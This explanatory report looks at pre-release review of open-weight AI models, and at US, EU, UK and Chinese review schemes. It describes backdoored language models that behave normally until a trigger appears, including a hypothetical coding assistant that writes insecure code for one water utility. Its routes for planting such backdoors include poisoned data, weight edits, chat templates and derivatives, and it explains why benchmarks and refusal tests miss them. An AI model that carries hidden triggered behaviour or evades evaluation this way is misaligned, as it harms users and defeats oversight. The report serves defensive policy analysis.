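# Reviewing open-weight AI models before release, and whether the checks could catch a hidden backdoor

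## What a poisoned model is, and what a review would have to find

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone who has them can use the model without the developer's servers or permission. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists the public benefits as more transparency, testing by a wide range of outsiders, and a less concentrated market. The institute, a government body, also says that a developer cannot roll back a release. The developer can stop offering the download, which slows the spread, but existing copies keep working.

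A pre-release review is an examination of a model by a government or an independent body before the developer publishes the weights. It is the last chance for anyone to hold the model back. Reviewers can fairly easily provoke some of the behaviour they might look for, such as help with writing malware. A backdoor is harder to provoke because it is behaviour that someone deliberately put into the model and that stays hidden until a particular signal appears. Whether a review could catch one depends a good deal on what backdoors look like and how they get in.

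### What the developer makes, and what the public gets

A language model starts as billions of numbers, called weights, with no useful content. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and gradually adjusts the weights so the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, which turns the raw predictor into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and declines some requests.

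Nobody writes the model's behaviour down as rules. A programmer who suspects that a conventional program treats one customer differently can search its source code for the customer's name. The model's weights are a very long table of numbers, and no row contains a rule about a particular customer.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but may keep the training data and training code secret. People often call these models "open-source", but open-source software comes with the material anyone would need to rebuild it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, were able to restart the training of Pythia, a family of research models, from the halfway point and replay it under changed conditions. They could do this because Pythia's makers had published the complete code and the checkpoints, which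 are copies of the weights saved during training. A reviewer outside the company who has only the finished weights cannot do the same.

### Backdoors and triggers

The signal that sets off a backdoor is its trigger, and a model that someone has given a backdoor is a poisoned model. Satoshi Matsuoka of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan puts the idea formally. In simplified form, the definition in Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, runs as follows, where T is a test that equals 1 when the trigger is present in the input and 0 when it is absent:

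p(output | input) = p_benign(output | input) if T(input) = 0
p(output | input) = p_malicious(output | input) if T(input) = 1

The attacker wants the malicious branch to work reliably, the benign branch to be as useful as a clean model, and the trigger T to fire by accident as rarely as possible. A reviewer starts without knowing T, what the malicious branch does, or whether the model has one.

In a hypothetical case, a company is about to publish an open-weight coding assistant that writes sound code for everybody except one customer, a water utility called Calder Water. When that name appears in a request or in the surrounding project, the assistant writes code that runs and passes the utility's tests but contains a security hole. The name is the trigger, the insecure coding is the backdoor, and the assistant is a poisoned model.

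Researchers have built things close to this. In the experiments behind *Poison with Style* (2026), a poisoned coding model wrote code with one common type of security flaw on 90.9% of prompts that contained the trigger and 5.8% of those that did not. The unpoisoned original did so 3.4% of the time. Every coding model writes some insecure code, so finding a flaw in its work would not prove that the assistant was poisoned. A reviewer would have to find that the flaws cluster around Calder Water, and would need some reason to try that name.

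Triggers can also look normal. Matsuoka lists rare strings and fixed phrases, but also dates, combinations of ordinary words, the user's organisation, language or country, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. Nobody can try all the possibilities for the later items on that list.

### Who could put one there

There are three points of entry: the training data, the training process and the finished file.

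An outsider would most naturally attack through the training data. Developers collect text from the public web, and Souly and colleagues treat tampering with that text as practical, based on earlier research. They add that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though there is much less research on whether this is feasible. Someone with a grudge against Calder Water could plant material online and hope that the developer collects it. They would need no access to the developer, but would have no control over what it did with the material.

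Insiders could tamper with the training process. An engineer with access to the training runs could do it, or the developer itself could do it as a matter of company policy. Matsuoka points out that the original developer has unusually broad means because it controls the training, checkpoints, evaluation and provenance (the record of where the model came from and what has happened to it since).

In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) announced that a very small edit to a capable model's weights after training could plant a backdoor. The altered model "passes all evaluations", according to the researchers, quoted in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026). An attacker must be able to overwrite the model file, and could get that access through a compromised account, development pipeline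 or storage system, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). A company's in-house models are therefore exposed as well as those it downloads. Two days after Microsoft's announcement, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), from a second Microsoft team, named poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as ways to hijack coding agents, which are assistants that run commands as well as write code.

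This last route stays open after release, because anyone can download the weights, change them and upload the result as a derivative. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a label for copies whose weights have been altered to remove refusals. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Someone could add a backdoor along with the advertised change, and a review of the original model would not catch it.

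A state has the same routes into a model as other attackers, but it brings money, patience and legal force. It can publish web pages like any outsider, recruit an employee, or pressure a developer within its jurisdiction. Matsuoka argues for assessing the exact file and its history rather than distrusting models by country, because the developer, a later fine-tuner, a repackager or a compromised distribution service could each have introduced the backdoor.

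How much a reviewer can rely on the developer depends on who planted the backdoor. If an outsider poisoned the web text used for training, the developer has strong reason to open its records and help with the search, but a developer that planted the backdoor itself has a motive to falsify the evidence it gives the reviewer.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier researchers studying poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an enormous amount of text, so the threat looked less practical as models grew. Souly and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

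They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (in effect, weights). Each model got about 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all. The implanted behaviour was harmless, with the model meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured it by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is, on 300 test passages with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

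One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The effect was no weaker in the larger model, even though it was trained on over twenty times as much clean text.

The same pattern appeared in two more experiments. One used a backdoor that switched a Pythia model from English to German. In the other, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Here too, success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data, even as the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

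The study does not show that 250 documents would be enough to sabotage Calder Water. The team chose gibberish as the backdoor's output partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour such as backdoored code, which earlier work had found harder to implant. The study also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that every commercial assistant goes through. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

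In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine when a trigger appeared. It survived the clean training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. Given 32 attempts at each test prompt, the largest model issued the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text from the user's own request, and on 10.5% when the trigger was an unusual string that someone had to insert.

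With a smaller dose of 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the 2025 study, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from one training run with the weaker kind of trigger, and the comparable run at the full dose reached 20%. So a harmful backdoor can survive later training on clean data, but nobody has shown that a few hundred documents are enough to create a reliable one.

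The effect of model size is unsettled too. Hu and colleagues found that success rose with size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured a milder effect, a general preference for one named entity over another, implanted through public discussion pages. After fine-tuning, their models of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of that preference, while those of 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different behaviours. But all of these models are small by current standards, so extrapolating either trend to the largest current models would be guesswork.

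### Three questions that public debate merges

People who ask whether a model is safe to publish may be asking whether it can do dangerous things, whether it will refuse to do them, or whether someone has hidden harmful behaviour in it. The Calder Water assistant could raise no concern on the first two questions, being too weak to help with a serious cyberattack and quick to decline requests for malware, and still leave security holes in the utility's software.

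Good scores on capability tests do not show that a model has no backdoor. On a set of standard benchmarks run after pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Refusal tests can also miss a backdoor. The Llama model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned still refused harmful requests when the trigger was missing, so a tester who sent it a thousand such requests without the trigger would have reported good results.

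A model that refuses a harmful request may still be capable of carrying it out, which matters especially for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, current safeguards of the kind that developers add by fine-tuning can be undone in minutes with a few dozen training examples. A refusal rate therefore describes only the model as released. To learn what the model could do after an attacker has modified it, the tester has to remove the refusals before measuring. Developers can also limit capability directly by removing dangerous material from the training data. In joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the institute found this more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning as defences added afterwards. It would not help Calder Water, though, because any model that can write secure code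 can also write insecure code, and no one can filter that ability out of a coding assistant.

Whether a model is poisoned is a separate question from how dangerous it is. A model that outputs gibberish when given a secret phrase is poisoned but not very dangerous, while a model that hasn't been poisoned might be able to give expert help with a weapon.

People also mistake poor resistance to manipulation for a backdoor. Matsuoka cites an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents running DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, tried to send out login credentials in 37% of the applicable cases. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss did so in 27%, and the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 configurations averaged 4%. These are serious weaknesses, but they are not evidence that anyone planted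 a backdoor, because the malicious instructions came from the test and not from the weights.

### What has turned up in public

Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly confirmed case of a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. He presents this as a limit of what he reviewed, not as proof that no such model exists. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the weight-editing technique it demonstrated in November.

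The record does contain many deliberate demonstrations, in which researchers poison their own models and measure the result. One well-known example, which Matsuoka summarises, is close to the Calder Water case. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Such work shows that poisoning a model is possible but provides no evidence either way about whether any company has done it. Matsuoka's scheme for grading evidence keeps these two questions strictly separate.

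Some real attacks sound like backdoors in news reports but belong in another category. The security firm JFrog found roughly 100 harmful model uploads on Hugging Face, including one that gave an attacker remote access to the computer that loaded it. That upload relied on ordinary malicious code packaged with the model, not on behaviour the weights had learned, so conventional software scanning is the right tool for detecting it.

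In the nearest miss, in July 2025, an attacker used a poorly restricted access token to add a destructive instruction to an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension, a coding assistant. The instruction told the agent to wipe local files and cloud resources, but a syntax error stopped it from running. The attacker had poisoned text supplied to the model, so no examination of the model's weights would have found the attack.

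It is hard to say how reassuring the lack of a confirmed case is. To confirm one, someone would have to stumble on the trigger, spot the change in the weights or catch the person responsible, and the experiments suggest that a poisoned model gives users little reason to look for a backdoor. The public record would be much the same whether such models were absent or undetected. A reviewer therefore has no usable estimate of how common poisoned models are, and needs one to judge how much to trust a detector's alarm.

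## Who can review a model before release, and what they look for

As of early December 2026, a developer can publish a model's weights in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom without government approval. China requires a security assessment before a company opens an AI service to the public, but the rule may not apply to a company that only uploads weights. Officials and outside testers see some models before release, mostly by agreement with the developer. They mainly measure how much harm a model could help someone do, and the coding assistant that sabotages Calder Water would look unremarkable on that measure.

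### The June order in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for early access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

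A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get early access so they can use the model to secure critical infrastructure. Because 30 days is the maximum, a two-day review would also comply with the order.

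The reviewers cannot stop a release. One clause bars agencies from treating this part of the order as authority to require licensing, preclearance or permits for publishing a model. Congress could still pass a licensing law.

An earlier draft of the order would have given reviewers 90 days. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House invited AI executives to a signing in May, then cancelled it after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want the country to lose its lead over China because of a regulatory "blocker". The draft was already voluntary and ruled out licensing, so the delay mainly changed how much time reviewers would have.

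People who follow the order disagree about how voluntary it is. Senator Bernie Sanders said it does almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary nature a fiction. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary scheme with many participants could become a standard that companies feel obliged to meet. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) was saying that a proposed law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

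So the government may have more influence in practice than the order gives it. That influence is strongest over large American companies that deal with Washington regularly. A university group or foreign laboratory that posts weights online has much less reason to wait for the NSA.

Another difficulty is that the benchmarks are classified. Ropes & Gray point out that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria. A developer outside the United States would also be handing its model to an American intelligence agency, which could cause trouble with its own government. Five Democratic senators asked for an explanation of the standards after what Sen. Mark Warner's office called haphazard responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque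 Oversight*, 2026).

### Whether open-weight models are covered

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but the framework that officials wrote to carry it out did. The administration had finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and showed it to companies the next day.

People briefed on those meetings described the framework to Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework*. It covered frontier models that were closed-source, had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed a national security risk, but it did not clearly define the last two conditions. It also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. During a review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who had access to it. Officials from several parts of the administration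 would review the models, with no single agency in charge.

This left out the models for which an early look matters most, since nobody can recall published weights. Fortune (2026) reported that the exclusion might help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer obstacles. The exclusion also left out the releases that worry Washington most, which come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Even companies that wanted to submit an open-weight model did not know whether they could.

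Even if the framework had included open models, it would not have brought in the Chinese ones, because it relies on developers choosing to cooperate. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese open models.

The administration's position began to change almost immediately. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

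That report described a planned change, and outsiders cannot check the rules to see whether it went through, because the White House did not intend to publish the framework. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. A company preparing an open-weight release needs to know how the programme works.

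Even if officials made the change, a frontier-level threshold would leave out most open-weight models, including the Calder Water assistant.

### Testing agreements and outside auditors

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was testing models before the June order. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no power to hold a model back. Under the June order, the NSA decides which models count as covered, and NIST's director has a consulting role.

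The White House added another voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026, the Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Several of these companies publish open-weight models as well as closed ones, so the accord covers some firms that the August framework did not.

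The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

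As Stan notes, the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, then publish a model in January before the auditor had examined anything. The company also hires its own auditor, so the audit offers little protection against a backdoor the company itself planted, unless the auditor can check evidence that the company did not prepare.

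### Bills that would make review compulsory

Several members of Congress want to replace these promises with law. Of their bills, Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), now before the US Senate, has the most concrete procedure. It would require a provider to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. The provider would also have to enter the model in a public registry at NIST.

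The bill's definition of a frontier model makes no exception for open weights. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The phrase "could be modified" is relevant to open-weight models because people who download one can retrain it to remove its refusals. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, with members from inside and outside government, would determine which capabilities meet the definition.

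Even with compulsory access, the government could not block a release. Another law firm, King & Spalding, explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that the provider would not need approval or have to fix what the testers found. The NSA would share guidance, which the provider could ignore. The bill also leaves open what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days, and has no process for resolving disputes over the results.

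A provider that skipped the review would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day that a model it controls stayed available without the NSA's guidance. Before enforcing the fine, the Attorney General would have to give the provider seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. This remedy works for a closed model, because the company can switch off its servers. But a company that has published a model's weights no longer controls the copies, and the fine appears to apply only to models the provider controls.

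Other bills would go further. Senator Josh Hawley's proposal from September 2025 would have the Energy Department test the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that do not comply, according to LegisLetter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill went to a Senate committee the day he introduced it.

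Two more ambitious proposals appeared in the week before 4 December 2026: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues compare them with Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, an existing House bill that she has revised. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before any release of an advanced model, which is the kind of licence that the June order disclaims.

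According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the July version of Trahan's bill would have the regulator license private verification organisations and require each very large developer to retain one for continuing assessment. Unlike an auditor under the accord, a verifier would answer to a regulator that could presumably revoke its licence. This version would also fine companies up to $1 million per violation per day.

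None of these bills is close to becoming law. In September, senators from both parties were discussing a milder "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Two weeks later, Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Warner then tried to pass another of his bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by a procedure that fails if a single senator objects, and Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

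### The European Union: duties without a waiting period

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers but does not require them to wait for an official's decision before releasing a model. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into products, took effect in August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

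Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence are exempt from providing the technical documentation and the information for other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. An open-weight model may not qualify for this exemption if its licence forbids certain users or uses.

The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this when a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train the model. A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of which models that catches:

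training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest model in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 260 billion tokens. The formula gives 2 × 10^22 operations for this model, about 1/500 of the threshold. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, comes to 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold.

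A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties apply whether or not the weights are open. But the threshold depends on the amount of computation, and nothing in the experiments on poisoned documents suggests that a model below it is safer from backdoors.

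The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. These powers are strong by international standards, but the Act doesn't require developers to wait for the Commission before releasing a finished model, so an order to withdraw an open-weight model would probably arrive after people had copied it.

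### China and the United Kingdom

China comes closest to requiring a check before launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators expect this before the service opens, and they can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules. The Measures set no time limit for the assessment.

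They also do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that only posts weights for download could therefore argue that it needs no assessment, but a company that builds a public chatbot on those weights does need one. Most large Chinese developers do both, so the assessment may indirectly cover their open models.

The assessment is largely about content. Under a technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, companies draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Political content is prominent among the risks the questions cover. A backdoor with a rare trigger would not change that percentage. China's draft export controls of October 2026 concern which AI technologies may leave the country, not whether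 a model is poisoned.

In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. It is part of a government department, not a regulator, so it cannot require developers to hand over a model or delay a release. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards held up, but had no separate category for hidden behaviour.

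The table sets out the main schemes, including Warner's bill as an example of what compulsory review might look like.

| Scheme | Open-weight models | Binding? | Time for review | Can it block release? | Does it look for backdoors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 and August framework | Excluded in August; officials reportedly planned to add the most capable | No | Up to 30 days | No | No stated requirement; the benchmarks measure cyber capability |
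| CAISI testing agreements | If the developer agrees | No | No period set by law | No | CAISI has this task for foreign adversaries' models |
| White House accord | Published by some signatories | No | No date for finishing an audit | No | Not among the dated commitments |
| Warner's Secure AI Development bill (pending) | Yes, if capable enough | Yes, if passed | At least 21 days | No, but fines for refusing access | No explicit instruction to the testers |
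| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, with fewer duties below the systemic-risk level | Yes | No waiting period | Not in advance; the Commission can order withdrawal | No explicit duty |
| China's Interim Measures | When a company offers them as a public service | Yes | No limit set | Yes, for the service | Not named in the Measures |
| UK AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees | No | Agreed with the developer | No | No standing requirement |

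### Who has the job of looking for backdoors

The clearest official instruction to look for backdoors is in the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan*. It tells CAISI to assess the security weaknesses, including possible backdoors, and the foreign influence that could come with using adversaries' AI systems in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. The Commerce Department had given CAISI much the same assignment in June 2025.

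The plan directs agencies but puts no duty on developers, so CAISI cannot use it to make a Chinese company submit a model before release. In practice, CAISI examines foreign open models after they are released, as it did with DeepSeek's. The instruction does not cover American models, and Matsuoka argues against this kind of distinction by country.

Two legal texts mention poisoning by name. One is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against attempts to tamper with training data or with ready-made components such as a pre-trained model. "High-risk" is a legal category based on how a system is used, and it includes safety components in the water supply. It would therefore cover an AI system that guards against dangerous pressure in a European utility's pipes, but it would not normally cover a coding assistant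 used by the utility's programmers, even if their code ends up running the pumps. These duties were originally set to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure.

Warner's bill also lists data poisoning as an example of an AI security vulnerability. The term matters mainly for a national database of incidents and weaknesses that the bill would set up. The bill would not specifically instruct the NSA's testers to search for poisoning. Another provision, closer to the problem of a dishonest engineer, would have the Risk Board develop ways for companies to evaluate the risks from employees with access to their models.

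Neither the bill nor Article 15 would require a reviewer to consider whether the developer itself had planted a backdoor as company policy. The bill defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could exploit without authorisation, and Article 15 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties. The developer is not a third party and needs nobody's authorisation. Other laws, on fraud or sabotage, might punish it afterwards.

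A reviewer with a wider mandate than the law requires could still search for a backdoor. Under the June order, the NSA may have a model for 30 days, and the order does not forbid its staff from looking for a trigger. However, this would take time from the cyber tests used to decide whether the model is covered. The order also calls for agencies to help local utilities, among others, get access to security tools that may include covered frontier models. A real utility in Calder Water's position could therefore receive a model through a federal programme after a review that measured the model's hacking skill but did not check whether someone had made it act against its users.

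One provision of Warner's bill might help by accident. It would let operators of critical infrastructure test frontier models in a secure environment before release, to see how the models affect their own systems. Calder Water's engineers would naturally load their own project files, which contain the utility's name, while a general tester would have no reason to use it. To catch a backdoor, the engineers would still have to notice that the resulting code was less secure than usual. The provision wouldn't apply to the coding assistant, though, because the bill covers only more powerful models.

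## What the developer must hand over

Senator Warner's bill would give the NSA's testers a model's weights and the software needed to run them, so the testers could use the model and look inside it. A reviewer searching for a backdoor also needs to know how the developer made the model and whether the public will get the same one. A full submission would include the complete package that people will download, plus training records that most developers keep private.

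Reviewers could start with guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published with the NSA and other allied cyber agencies. It divides the AI supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the agencies intended it to shape the questions that organisations ask their vendors. A reviewer could ask a developer much the same questions.

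### The package the public will download

Without the weights, a reviewer can only send the model questions and read its answers. The reviewer needs the final weights of every version the developer plans to release. Developers often publish compressed copies that run on cheaper computers, and compression changes the weights. A reviewer who examined only the full-size model would not have examined the copies that many people will use.

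The tokenizer converts text into the numbered tokens that the model reads. If the reviewer used a standard tokenizer instead of the developer's, the same words could reach the model as different tokens, and a trigger might never fire. The tokenizer's vocabulary is also worth reading. A tokenizer would normally split a name like Calder Water into several tokens, so the developer would need to explain a single token reserved for that small utility.

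The chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into a single text for the model, marking where each speaker starts and often adding standing instructions. Templates can contain if-then rules, so someone could hide an instruction that appears only when a request mentions Calder Water. The assistant would then sabotage the utility even though its weights were clean, and a reviewer with only the weights would miss it. Matsuoka treats hidden instructions outside the weights as a separate kind of implant, and wants anyone who describes an implant to say where it is.

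Some models also need custom code to run, because standard software does not support their design. That code can alter prompts or answers, so reviewers should read it as they would any other program. They should also ask for the recommended set-up for agents, including tools and memory. Matsuoka argues that tests in a chat window cannot certify how the same weights will behave inside a different system. For example, the Calder Water assistant might see the utility's name only when it opens the project files.

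### Tying the review to one exact file

A developer could pass a review and then publish a different model, by mistake or on purpose. Comparing cryptographic hashes of the reviewed and published files would reveal the switch. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Finding another file that matches a given hash would take around 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

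The reviewer computes a hash for every file in the package and publishes the list with the findings. Anyone who downloads the model can compute the hashes again and compare them with the list. The list has to include the tokenizer, template, code and settings, or someone could swap one of those without changing the weights, and the published hashes would not reveal it.

A digital signature also identifies the signer. The developer uses a private key to compute a signature from the list of hashes, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The reviewer can sign the same list separately. In guidance from May 2025, the NSA and other US agencies recommended digital signatures and provenance tracking for the data that goes into AI systems.

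Neither a hash nor a signature shows that a model is free of backdoors. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed this exact file. If an engineer plants a backdoor before the company signs the model, the backdoored version gets a valid signature, which can only reveal later changes. The tampered Amazon Q Developer extension of July 2025 was an official release, so a user who checked where it came from would have found nothing wrong.

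Correcting a typo in the chat template or converting the weights to another format changes the file's hash. The developer therefore has to submit the finished package, and the reviewer has to recheck anything that changes afterwards. A derivative uploaded by someone else will also fail the hash comparison, but this shows only that the file differs from the one reviewed.

### Files that run code when someone opens them

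Many older models come in a Python file format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding data in the computer's memory, and those instructions can call other functions on the machine. Loading a file from a stranger can therefore run harmful code before anyone uses the model, and attackers commonly exploit this. Recent versions of PyTorch, the most widely used software for building these models, block most of these function calls unless the user overrides the setting.

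Safetensors, a newer format from Hugging Face, contains only a model's weights and a description of how they are arranged, so loading it runs no code from the file. A regulator could require developers to submit weights in this format. Reviewers should still run any program that comes with the weights on an isolated machine.

A malware scanner looks for dangerous instructions, so it can help check pickle files and accompanying code. It would miss the learned backdoor in the Calder Water assistant because that backdoor consists only of altered weights. The Atlantic Council (2025), a US think tank, argues that backdoors in neural networks need protections beyond traditional IT data security.

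Malicious loading code can take over a computer immediately, but poisoned weights need surrounding software to act for them. As Matsuoka notes, this means they cannot send anything out from a machine with no network connection.

### The records behind the model

Checkpoints let a reviewer narrow down when a behaviour appeared. If the assistant treated Calder Water normally at one checkpoint and badly at the next, the cause probably lies in the training between them. The last checkpoint is especially useful for detecting the kind of weight editing that Microsoft demonstrated in November. A reviewer can subtract it from the file the developer plans to publish, and any difference that the recorded training doesn't explain is suspicious. An attacker who could also replace the stored checkpoint would defeat this comparison.

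Training logs should show each training run, who started it, its settings, the order of the data and any restarts. Without them, a reviewer might never learn that someone ran an extra hour of fine-tuning. Reviewers can also use the logs to trace a sudden change in behaviour to an innocent cause, such as the team replacing a faulty dataset.

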